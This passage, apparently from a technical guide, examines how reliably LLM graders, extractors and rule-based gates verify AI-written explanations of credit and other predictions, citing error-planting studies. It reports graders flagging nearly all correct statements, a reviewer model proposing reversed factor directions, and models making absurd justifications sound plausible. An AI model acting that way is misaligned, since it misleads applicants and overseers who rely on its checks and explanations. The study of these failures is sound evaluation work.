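A larger study, *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about what an accuracy grade measures. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Their rubric defined accuracy as faithfulness to the attributions, including correct signs and approximate magnitudes. Some explanations used SHAP values, some used attributions from another method, LIME, and some were written without access to attributions.

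| Attributions in the prompt | Average accuracy grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 |
| SHAP | 4.53 |
| None | 4.49 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that language models accurately report whatever information they receive. But when an explanation is written without attributions, there are no signs or magnitudes for it to match, so it should not have received an ordinary grade for matching them. The graders may have judged whether the text was generally correct. No human graders checked the graders' work, so a score of 4.5 is poor evidence that the directions in a narrative are right.

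The decimals in such scores can also look more precise than they are. Lukassen and colleagues used a method called G-Eval, which averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the grader assigns to each:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

If the grader gives a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the score is 4.6. The decimal comes from the grader's uncertainty between the two grades, not from a count of errors.

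In *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), a system predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and a language model explains the prediction. The grader, gpt-oss-20b, gave these explanations 0.761 out of 1 for faithfulness but gave only 0.753 to a plain text version of the SHAP values, which should have been almost perfectly faithful. The researchers caution that the SHAP values behind the plain text varied between runs, which may have lowered its score.

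Graders do better when they can see the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well three graders found errors in texts with and without the source material. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect grader. The graders scored 0.19 to 0.22 without the source and 0.34 to 0.48 with it. These texts were not explanations of predictions, and a short loan record should be easier to check, but a grader that has the record may still miss errors in the narrative.

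### Has the narrative covered enough?

The accuracy formulas do not directly penalise omissions. If a loan narrative leaves out the credit history, the least important input, all its scores can still be perfect. If it leaves out the loan length, the other two inputs each move up one place, and rank accuracy falls to zero. That zero is a sign of a real problem, but it is misleading because the narrative may have put the remaining inputs in the right order.

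Researchers measure completeness in several ways:

- Van den Bulck and colleagues take the share of the top three inputs that the narrative mentions.
- Zytek and colleagues use a grade of 0 if any input is missing, 1 if all inputs are present but a value or direction is missing, and 2 if nothing is missing.
- Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the share of required inputs for which the narrative gives the right name, value and direction.
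- Chandrasekaran and colleagues also calculate how much of the attribution belongs to the inputs that the narrative mentions.

The formula for the share of attribution is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K \cap M} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in K} |\phi_i|}$$

where $K$ is the set of inputs that count, $M$ is the set of inputs that the narrative mentions, and $|\phi_i|$ is the size of an input's SHAP value regardless of sign. In the loan case, the three sizes add up to 0.21. The measures give the following results:

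| Loan narrative | Inputs mentioned | Attribution covered | Name, value and direction right | Explingo grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faithful narrative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Loan length and balance only, both correct | 67% | 86% | 67% | 0 |
| Credit history only, correct | 33% | 14% | 33% | 0 |
| The faulty narrative | 100% | 100% | 33% | 1 |

Unlike a count of inputs, the share of attribution distinguishes a serious omission from a minor one. But the faulty narrative gets a full score on both measures, because they check only whether inputs are mentioned. A text that scores 86% may also be one-sided. For example, the narrative about loan length and balance leaves out the only factor in the applicant's favour.

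The coverage score depends heavily on the choice of $K$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues include only leading inputs with a SHAP value of at least 0.01 in size, and they exclude embeddings, which in their system are numerical codes for medical concepts with no plain-language meaning. Their score is therefore a share of the selected attributions, not of everything that influenced the prediction. Suppose the loan model had 14 more inputs, each with a SHAP value of 0.009, for a total of 0.126. A narrative about the original three inputs would cover 0.21 out of 0.336, or 62.5% of all attribution, but it would score 100% because the others fall below the threshold.

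In the heart failure study, coverage averaged 0.942 over 30 narratives written from the same patient data. The prompt contained a list of the main inputs prepared by code, so a high score is not surprising. The stricter measure, which requires the right name, value and direction, averaged 0.718. A smaller language model sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving two heart drugs when the record showed the patient was not. A measure based on mentions could still count both drugs as covered.

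Explanations with perfect completeness scores can still differ in how much they explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned all of the top three inputs in every narrative about law school applicants that Van den Bulck and colleagues collected. But when the prompt disclosed race and gender, the narratives for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants included a disclaimer that these had played no role. Narratives were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for the others. Non-white applicants therefore received less explanation on average.

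### What each method can detect

The two methods suit different errors:

| Error | Extraction and comparison | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Detectable if the narrative states a value | Detectable, with some misses |
| Reversed direction | Detectable | Detectable, but early Explingo prompts often missed it |
| Wrong order of importance | Detectable if the wording is clear | Untested in Explingo |
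| Invented input | Needs an additional rule | Depends on the rubric |
| Omitted input | Needs a completeness measure | Needs a completeness rubric |
| Wrong severity, or a false comparison | Needs additional fields | Possible if the record contains a scale or an average |

Invented inputs need a separate rule because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave any input that is not on the prediction model's list out of the accuracy calculation. If the loan narrative added that the applicant's age had counted, its scores would not change. A program can apply the rule by rejecting every narrative that mentions an input not on the list.

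Extraction lets a person inspect each step. If the code reports that credit history has the wrong sign, a reviewer can check the sentence, the extracted item and the SHAP value to find which is wrong. A grade of 0 does not identify the error. However, an extractor returns only the fields its designers specified, while a grader can in principle respond to any false statement. None of these studies ran both methods on the same narratives, so their accuracy figures do not show which method misses fewer errors.

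Neither method can confirm the assumptions that a narrative adds, such as "a longer loan leaves more time for things to go wrong". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had their extractor return these too, and tried to test them with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a sentence of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

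If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The researchers then rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five.

The method failed on assumptions from real narratives. When language models explained the inverted tables, they had to justify absurd claims, but the perplexity of their assumptions did not consistently rise. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the models made their justifications sound as plausible as possible. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also found the measure uninformative in a pilot test and dropped it.

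## How often do the checks themselves fail?

A checker can pass a faulty narrative (false acceptance) or block a faithful one (false rejection). Neither rate means much alone, because a checker could avoid all false acceptances by blocking every narrative, or all false rejections by passing every one.

### Planting known errors

To measure false acceptance, testers need narratives whose errors they already know. They can get them by taking faithful narratives and planting one error in each. For the invented loan, the pairs could look like this:

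| Error type | Faithful text | Text with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "The loan's length, 48 months" | "The loan's length, 36 months" |
| Direction | "A good credit history lowered it slightly" | "A good credit history raised it slightly" |
| Order | "The loan's length raised the estimate most" | "The low checking balance raised the estimate most" |

Each text has only one error so that testers can tell which kinds of error the checker detects. The faulty loan narrative had three, so a checker that detected only the 36 months error would still reject it, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the checker could also detect reversed directions. The unaltered texts are the controls, and the share of them that the checker rejects is its false rejection rate.

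Testers can also change the record instead of the text. The sentence "A good credit history raised the risk" is false for the loan record but would be true if credit history's SHAP value were changed to +0.03. A grader that relies on common sense will probably reject the sentence in both cases.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used this kind of control. Its graders had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Each answer appeared with two dates, one before the replacement, when the citation was correct, and one after, when it was wrong. In a pilot, these pairs showed that one model flagged almost every citation of a replaced standard, whatever the answer's date.

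Shah and colleagues also counted an error as caught only if the grader gave the right reason. This requirement changed the results little for wrong answers but a lot for correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer standard, though it never claimed that the standard had been replaced. A gate that blocks a text after any objection would wrongly reject all 22.

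Finally, the test cases should exclude any used to tune the checker, because results on those cases are likely to be too favourable.

### Detection rates for values and whole statements

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) tests a system that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices. A language model drafts the text, and the system checks the draft against the source material for content that the model invented or left out. The researchers planted both kinds of error and ran 100 tests per component.

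| What the system compared | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, such as dates and serial numbers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Text similarity | 72% | 65% |

Pattern matching can compare two dates exactly, but it can still miss errors because the program has to find the values first. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well their patterns cover the material. Whole statements are harder to check because a plausible false statement can be very similar to the true one. For example, "The credit history raised the risk" differs from the correct sentence by one word. Omissions are harder still because the draft contains no sentence to compare, so the system has to infer from a weak match that something is missing.

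The tests included correct statements as controls, but the published results give only detection rates, not how often the system flagged correct text.

### Graders that object to everything

The missing figure can be the decisive one, as Panda (2026) found in *FINVERBENCH* when testing whether language models can spot errors in financial statements. Panda planted errors in the statements of 43 large US companies by changing one number at a time by 0.5% to 20%. The main comparison used 62 statements with an error and 43 without.

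Many models found every planted error, but nine of the fourteen complete runs also flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the seven models that flagged every clean statement, so their perfect detection rates are uninformative. Only the older Claude Sonnet 4 got all 105 cases right.

GPT-4.1 raised 41 false alarms, and in 39 of them it correctly computed a discrepancy but got the cause wrong. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The statement did not list the other current assets. Panda's prompt probably contributed, because it included an instruction to check simplified sums of this kind.

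The same mistake is easy to make when checking explanations of predictions. The German Credit prompt left out most of the SHAP values, so a grader told to check their sum could object to almost every faithful narrative.

Panda also found that carelessly planted errors are too easy to detect. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted figures, Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. In the loan case, a planted term of "36.4 months" would stand out in the same way.

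### Planted errors that match the rules

*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that looks for inconsistencies in tables of clinical trial results. The researchers simulated ten cancer trials and produced two sets of tables for each, one clean and one with 15 planted errors, such as percentages that did not match the counts. When the tables used the expected labels, PROVE found every error and raised no false alarms.

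After the researchers reworded the labels, the program found 53% of the errors when it required an exact match and 59% when it accepted similar spellings. When a language model matched the new labels to the expected ones, the detection rate rose to 99.3%. Ordinary code compared the numbers in every version, so the gain came entirely from matching the labels better. An extractor has the same role as that language model when checking a narrative.

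Human reviewers did much worse. Seven biostatisticians, who each had between 15 minutes and an hour, found 47% of the errors on average, and only about half of the problems they reported were planted errors.

PROVE's 99.3% comes from planted errors that all broke rules the program already contained. Lu and colleagues warn that their detection rates apply only to errors covered by these rules, not to errors that occur naturally in trial reports. Measuring detection of natural errors would require outside evidence, such as problems that reviewers had found in real reports.

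Panda's study included a conventional program that checked 15 accounting relationships. The program caught every planted error in the links between financial statements, because its rules covered those links, but only 14% of the errors in year-to-year comparisons. Overall, it caught 52.8% of the 1,942 planted errors, with no false alarms. Panda then extended the program to 30 relationships. The expanded version caught every error but also flagged every clean statement, because some of the new rules did not hold for incomplete data.

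A lender that tries to reproduce PROVE's result with its own checker could easily overstate how well the checker works. If the test contained only wrong values, directions and ranks, an extractor that returns only those three items might get a perfect score while missing every invented input.

### Are planted errors like natural ones?

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so a result on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. In an extreme example, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the embeddings of an answer and its source. The false alarm rate was 0% on synthetic errors, made by swapping answers between questions, but 100% on errors written by ChatGPT. Most of the ChatGPT errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, so they stayed close to the source in meaning. The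 equivalent of a swapped answer would be a narrative about a different applicant, which almost any checker would catch.

Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector that learned from planted errors in reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 genuine errors, but it also flagged 22.1% of the others, which is roughly 250 false alarms.

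Natural errors are the better test, but good language models make few of them, so *OptArgus* (2026), which tests the detection of errors in mathematical models, left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its natural test set. The same problem would arise with narratives, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only about 1.4% of directions wrong in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues. At that rate, with three directions per narrative, someone would have to check about 2,400 narratives by hand to collect 100 such errors.

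A compromise is to plant sign errors like the most common natural ones, in which the explanation gives a favourable input as a reason for refusal. Flipping signs at random would produce too few of these errors, and they are the ones most likely to sound right to a grader.

A checker's overall miss rate also depends on the mix of error types. Suppose a checker misses 2% of value errors and 20% of sign errors. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would miss 11% of errors. But GPT-4o mini got 28.8% of directions wrong and about 4.5% of values, so sign errors would make up roughly 86% of the two types combined. On that mix, the checker would miss nearly 18%. If testers report the miss rate for each type separately, others can recalculate the overall rate for their own language model.

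### Do a grader's reasons explain its score?

Some graders list the errors they find before giving a score. A lender might read such a list to learn why a narrative failed. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested whether the scores depend on the lists.

Three open models from 2024 graded summaries and stories. For each problem, the model quoted the passage, explained what was wrong and rated the severity from 1 to 5. It then gave the whole text a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered the list of problems and had the same model score the text again. If the score depended on the list, more severe errors should have lowered it.

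Changing the listed errors often left the score unchanged. In one test, the researchers added a critical error covering the entire text, with maximum severity and an explanation that it completely compromised the quality. For the factual consistency of news summaries in one dataset, this changed the score in 51% of cases for Nemotron, 47% for Gemma and 24% for Qwen. In a representative set of Nemotron's grades, removing all but one of the listed errors changed the score in only 32% to 37% of cases.

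In the same set, more than 90% of the texts with the highest score kept it when the researchers made the listed errors more severe. The result therefore can't be explained by the scores that were already at the minimum and could not fall.

A gate can avoid this problem by ignoring the score. For example, code can reject any narrative for which the grader lists a reversed direction. The paper mentions an existing metric, TIGERScore, that adds up penalties for the listed errors, so its score always follows from them, but it agrees less well with human judgments. The list may also be wrong, and both methods miss any error the grader didn't list.

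### How many faulty narratives get through?

The share of faulty narratives among those that readers see depends on the share $p$ of narratives that were faulty before the check, the false acceptance rate $m$ and the false rejection rate $r$.

$$\text{faulty share after the check} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

The grader of Zytek and colleagues caught 15 of 16 inaccurate narratives and wrongly blocked 1 of 34 accurate ones. Assume that 30% of narratives are faulty, which is close to the 31 in 100 that He and Martens's extractor flagged before any correction. Out of 1,000 narratives:

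- 300 are faulty, and the grader passes 1/16 of them, or about 19.
- 700 are faithful, and the grader passes 33/34 of them, or about 679.

Readers therefore see 698 narratives, of which 19 are faulty. The check has cut the share of faulty narratives from 30% to 2.7%.

The miss rate in this estimate comes from only 16 cases, and the true rate could be about 30%. In that case, 90 faulty narratives would pass and almost 12% of the accepted narratives would be faulty. Uncertainty about false rejection matters much less. If the grader blocked 15% of faithful narratives, the faulty share of accepted narratives would rise only from 2.7% to 3.1%.

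The quality of the language model that writes the narratives also has a large effect:

| Faulty before the check | Faulty after, if the grader misses 1 in 16 | Faulty after, if it misses 30% | Faithful share of blocked narratives, if it misses 1 in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 12% | 7% |
| 60% | 8.8% | 32% | 2% |

With a good writer, few faulty narratives remain, but over a third of the narratives the checker blocks are faithful. Someone who reviewed the blocked narratives might start to distrust the checker even though its error rates had not changed.

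A larger test would narrow the range. If a checker has a true miss rate of $m$, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent planted errors is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$m \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A checker that catches all of 300 planted errors therefore probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 raised none on Panda's 43 clean statements, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7% by the formula, or 8.2% by Panda's slightly more cautious method.

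### Do two checks catch more than one?

Suppose a lender uses two checks that each miss 10% of faulty narratives, and blocks a narrative if either check flags it. If both checks miss the same faulty narratives, 10% still get through. If they never miss the same one, none get through. If their misses are independent, 1% get through (10% of 10%).

For two checks with the same miss rate $m$, the combined rate is

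$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $m = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 4.6%, more than four times the rate for independent checks.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models that have no source to consult. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, planted wrong numbers and names in short factual claims and showed them to three small models from different companies. The average correlation between two models' misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three models accepted the same false number in 15.9% of the cases analysed, about three times the rate expected if their misses were independent. For false names, the figure was 3.1%, which was 18 times the expected rate.

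Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ models with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

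Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 between them are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% of the pairs right, and its best member alone got 71.8%. Asking one model repeatedly probably helps even less. Zytek and colleagues had their grader grade each narrative five times and set an alert for any narrative on which fewer than four grades agreed, but the alert never went off.

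Access to the source helps considerably. When Zhou and Lin gave their three models a trusted reference text, there were no longer any of these false claims that all three accepted. A grounding check always has such a source. But the planted errors were easy to spot because they directly contradicted the reference. On harder scientific claims, some correlation remained even with the source.

Checks that rely on the same source can also fail together. Shah and colleagues gave their graders the text of both standards and a list of which standards had been replaced, then removed half the entries from the list. For 24 errors, the damaged list showed the old standard as still in force, so a simple lookup would miss them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of them with only the texts, but just 1 when it also had the list. With a warning that the list was incomplete, it caught 22 but raised false alarms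 again.

A lender could create a similar dependence by telling a grader that the numeric consistency check found no errors. The grader might then approve "48 months of credit history" because the number had already passed. The lender can avoid this by running the two checks separately.

Checks that work in different ways are more likely to miss different errors. A numeric consistency check can't detect a reversed verb, but it won't misread "36 months" as 48 just because 48 is more usual. Two extractors may both misread a surprising direction, even if they come from different companies. The only way to find out whether two checks miss the same errors is to run both on the same set of planted errors and count the ones that both miss.

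Stacking checks can also increase false rejections. Two checks that each block 3% of faithful narratives together block between 3%, if they block the same ones, and 6%, if they block entirely different ones. For faulty narratives, it is better if the checks never make the same mistakes, because a faulty narrative gets through only when both checks miss it.

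## What happens when an explanation fails a check?

A lender that blocks a narrative still has to tell the applicant something. It can ask the language model for a new version, or it can show a chart, a text based on a template or an explanation from a staff member.

### Asking the language model to rewrite

He and Martens tested rewriting on their 100 deliberately weak narratives from DeepSeek-V3, about 30 of which had reported errors. The narratives explained predictions about school results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes.

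In each round, an extractor and code checked a narrative against the SHAP table. If there was a mismatch, the writer received feedback along with the original prompt, which included the table, and produced a new version. Each narrative went through at most two rewrites. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- An error report names the input and the type of error, for example that the savings have an error in their value. It does not give the correct value.
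- Detailed advice adds the correction, such as the right value or the place where a sentence should go. Code wrote this advice, and in one version a language model then shortened it.
- A coherence review adds suggestions from another language model on how to make the text flow better.

Within each run, the same model did every job that needed a language model. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had reported errors after two rewrites:

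| Language model | Error report only | Advice from code | Shortened advice | Advice from code, plus coherence review | Shortened advice, plus coherence review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 | 24 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 41 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 | 35 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with only the error report, which cut its count from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. Detailed advice left 8 or 9. DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama needed the detailed advice. DeepSeek failed to fix 14 narratives from error reports, 10 of them because the report did not specify the correction. He and Martens think Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may have looked up the right figures in the prompt.

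He and Martens considered the designs comparable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 once they discounted extraction mistakes. Some narratives that still failed after detailed advice were arguably faithful, but the extractor had misread vague phrases such as "a minor boost". The error report left the model free to replace these phrases with explicit ranks, which the extractor could read. Detailed advice focused on moving sentences. In the pupil narrative that introduced the least important factor with "most critically", the advice was to reorder factors that were already in the right order. The model changed nothing, so the misleading phrase stayed in.

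The coherence review undid most of the improvement. Some of its suggestions were harmless, such as starting a sentence with "In contrast", but others conflicted with the data. In a credit narrative, the reviewer suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which would have broken the order of importance. It could also propose reversing the direction of a factor's effect to make the text more plausible. In one design with this review, Mistral's rank accuracy fell from about 90% to 75%. The designs with a coherence review also rewrote every narrative twice, including the 70 or so that were faithful at the start, so the extra rewriting may have caused part of the damage. A lender that wants a smoother text could edit for style first and run the grounding checks on the final version.

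When He and Martens allowed up to nine rewrites with advice from code, most models stopped improving after two. At the end, 27 narratives across the five models still had reported errors. The extractor had misread 23 of these, so rewriting them further would have meant changing faithful narratives. In the other four, the advice was confusing.

The task also gets harder as narratives cover more inputs. With eight inputs instead of four, Mistral's final accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4%, though DeepSeek's hardly changed. Running all five designs on the 100 narratives with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost only 10.70 euros, or about two cents per narrative for each design.

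### The extractor both guides and scores the rewriting

These experiments used the same extractor to identify which narratives needed rewriting and to count the errors at the end. If it missed an error, the error stayed in the text and did not appear in the results.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 narratives are faulty, that the extractor misses 10% of faulty narratives at each reading, and that each round of rewriting fixes 80% of the faulty narratives it flags. After two rounds, the extractor would flag about 9 narratives, but about 45 would still be faulty. Thirty of those would have passed the first check, so the system would never have rewritten them.

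He and Martens reviewed the narratives that still had reported errors and found that some were faithful, but they did not look for errors that the extractor had missed. The count of 3 narratives left with errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be too high or too low.

Replacing the single extractor with a vote among all five language models, which was meant to make extraction more reliable, reduced the number of reported failures in 19 of the 25 combinations of model and design. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the error report, the number fell from 3 to 1. But with DeepSeek as the writer, voting made the result worse in four of the five designs and didn't help in the fifth. DeepSeek seems to have been the best extractor, and the others could outvote it. A review of 18 narratives that the vote had misread found that DeepSeek had read 13 correctly and that all five models had misread four,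 which no vote could have fixed.

Voting also has the original problem, because the same vote guides the rewriting and scores it. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles in a system that explains diabetes and stroke predictions to patients, doctors and data scientists. A Qwen model writes the text, and a Gemma model reviews it and can send it back for rewriting at most twice. A rule-based program and an extractor based on GPT-5.4-mini then score the result. In one case, the Gemma model rejected a text for patients that listed every factor as a reason for a positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had counted against it.

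Their scores suggest that a recent model may make few errors that need correcting. When the Qwen model wrote a general narrative in one attempt, without a reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini marked every value, direction and rank as correct. The rule-based program marked 97.2% of the directions as correct, but it relies on fixed phrases, so it is less reliable when a text expresses a direction indirectly.

Rewriting can also make the prose more repetitive. In the Qwen model's single-attempt narratives, about 24% of three-word sequences were repetitions, compared with 36% in a simple version with a reviewer and rewrites. The share was only 4% to 13% in the full system, which also rewrites but plans each text before writing it.

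### A template that passes every rule

If rewriting fails or the language model does not answer, the system can use a fallback generator. This is code that produces an explanation without a language model, usually by filling in a template.

Klymenko built a system of this kind for industrial alarms. Detection software monitors a sensor, such as one that measures the level in a tank. When a reading is unusual, the software attributes it to a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted in transit, or leaves the cause undetermined. It was right in 90% of the test incidents. Four language models that received the same evidence without the decision were right in 47% to 59%, so Klymenko uses them only to explain the decision.

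The language model replies with a cause, a short explanation and a recommended next check for the operator. The reply has to pass six rules:

1. It is one JSON object with the three required text fields.
2. The stated cause is the one that the software decided on.
3. Every number in the explanation matches a number in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check is on the list of permitted checks for that cause.
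5. No sentence asserts a different cause. The program tests this with a list of phrases for each cause, and allows sentences that deny the other cause.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

The gate combines the rules by multiplication:

$$G(F,r) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} R_i(F,r)$$

Here $F$ is the information about the alarm and $r$ is the reply. $R_i$ is one if the reply passes rule $i$ and zero if it fails, so $G$ is one only if the reply passes all six. The operator then sees

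$$E(F,r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } G(F,r) = 1 \\ T(F) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T(F)$ is the text from the template. A failed call to the language model counts as $G = 0$.

The template gives the decided cause and what it means, the first two lines of evidence, the relevant times and the first permitted check. An automated test confirms that this text passes all six rules for every cause, so the operator always sees an explanation that satisfies the rules, whatever the language model writes. An explanation can still be wrong in ways the rules do not check, and some that passed misdescribed the evidence.

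Klymenko ran the system on 260 simulated incidents with four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. One model ran twice, through two software frameworks, so there were 1,300 explanations in all. The gate accepted 1,296. All four rejections came from Mistral 7B, which had left out the closing brace of the JSON object. No reply broke any of the other five rules.

Klymenko also simulated failures of the server that runs the language model, with five incidents for each type of failure and framework. The template appeared every time:

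| Failure | Attempts | Longest wait for the template |
|---|---|---|
| The server returned an error each time | 3 | 2.1 seconds |
| The server asked the system to wait 60 seconds | 1 | 0.004 seconds |
| The server did not respond | 3 | 10.3 seconds |
| The server sent a malformed response | 1 | 0.005 seconds |

The longest wait depends on the time limits, which were strict in this test. The system gave the server three seconds per attempt, but the largest model normally took about 15 seconds to write an explanation, so most of its explanations would have timed out. In the main experiment, Klymenko allowed 120 seconds per attempt and 300 seconds in total, so an operator could wait up to five minutes for the template if the server stopped responding.

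Klymenko suggests avoiding this trade-off by showing the template immediately and replacing it when the model's explanation arrives. That would suit an operator watching a screen, but it would be awkward for a loan applicant, who might read one explanation and find a different one a moment later, even if both were correct.

### Why keep a gate that rejects almost nothing?

The gate blocked four explanations out of 1,300, all for a missing brace. Klymenko defends keeping it on the grounds that the models followed the rules because the prompt listed them, and prompts and models change. If a new version of the model started to invent numbers, the gate would keep those explanations from the operator even if no one had noticed the change.

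The test also cannot show that the models never break the rules. Each model explained 260 incidents with no observed errors in causes, numbers or recommended checks, but by the $3/n$ rule for zero observed errors, its true error rate could still be around 1%. In a plant with 10,000 alarms a year, that would be about 100 wrong explanations.

Other systems would use their gates far more often. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks for credit narratives: every input mentioned must have been in the prompt's list of main factors, every direction must match its attribution, and the text must mention the most important factor. The phi-2 narrative about the $92,000 loan failed all three. Pratama and Tseng recommend running these checks on every narrative and using a template instead if any check fails. They say the checks need little computation because the correct answers are already in memory,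 but a program still has to extract the stated directions from the prose, and extractors make mistakes at that step.

Pratama and Tseng had set phi-2 to pick the most probable token at every step, which makes its output repeatable, but they point out that this makes errors repeatable too. Running the same prompt again would have produced the same wrong narrative, so their system needed either different feedback or a different source of text.

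When a gate rejects almost nothing, a lender cannot tell from the results whether it still works. In Klymenko's test, a fault that made every rule return "pass" would raise the acceptance rate only from 99.7% to 100%. The lender can check by regularly sending narratives with planted errors through the live gate and confirming that it blocks them.

The same applies to the fallback generator. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system that helps restore electricity after an outage. Language models propose repair plans, choose one and explain the choice, all in JSON. If they return an invalid plan or choice, code takes over. To choose a plan, for example, the code scores each one higher for the power and critical loads it restores, and lower for each voltage or line limit it breaches. In tests on the largest network,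 all the replies were valid, so this code never ran. Klymenko's simulated server failures are a better test because they force the fallback to run.

### A template for the loan

For the invented loan, a fallback generator can be very short:

```python
PHRASES = {
    "loan_length": "The loan's length ({loan_length} months, "
                   "average {average_loan_length})",
    "checking_balance": "The {checking_balance} checking balance",
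    "credit_history": "The {credit_history} credit history",
}

def explain(record):
    text = (f"The model estimates a {record['risk']:.0%} risk that this "
            f"loan will not be repaid, compared with a base risk of "
            f"{record['base']:.0%}.")
    ranked = sorted(record["shap"].items(), key=lambda x: -abs(x[1]))
    for name, value in ranked:
        verb = "raised" if value > 0 else "lowered"
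        text += (f" {PHRASES[name].format(**record)} {verb} the estimate "
                 f"by {abs(value) * 100:.0f} percentage points.")
    return text
```

The code sorts the inputs by the size of their SHAP values, and the sign of each value determines the verb. It produces this text:

> The model estimates a 35% risk that this loan will not be repaid, compared with a base risk of 20%. The loan's length (48 months; the average is 18) raised the estimate by 12 percentage points, and the low checking balance raised it by 6. The good credit history lowered it by 3 percentage points.

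This is close to the faithful narrative of the same case, so a language model would add little here. It could add more in a case with many inputs, for example by comparing an unusual value with those of approved applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this for the "critical" credit history. A template can include such a comparison only if a programmer thought of it in advance.

The code also has faults that don't appear in the example. If an input has a SHAP value of zero, the code will write that it "lowered the estimate by 0 percentage points". With 17 inputs, it would produce 17 nearly identical sentences. A usable version would list only the main factors and add that other inputs also affected the estimate.

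The template needs special wording for the cases that language models find hardest, because those are the cases that will reach it most often. One is the applicant whose inputs all lowered the risk but whose lender has a strict threshold. The code above would list three favourable factors and leave the refusal unexplained. A separate branch could add this:

> None of these factors counted against you. The estimated risk of 14% is still above our limit of 10%.

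Since the template is ordinary code, a lender can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. The German Credit model has 17 inputs, so an explanation that lists three of them in order can do so in 17 × 16 × 15 = 4,080 ways. Each of the three can have either sign, which gives eight combinations of signs for each ordering and 32,640 cases in total. A program can generate and check all of them in seconds. It should also try extreme and missing values, which cause many of the faults in templates.

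The tests should compare each text with the answer that the test program expects. Passing the gate is not enough, because a gate that checks only numbers would accept a template with "raised" and "lowered" swapped. A gate that relies on a language model can also reject a correct template, because the extractor can misread it. A lender that uses such a gate should test the template in advance and then show it without sending it through the gate, since a misreading could leave the applicant with no explanation.

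### Charts, withheld text and human writers

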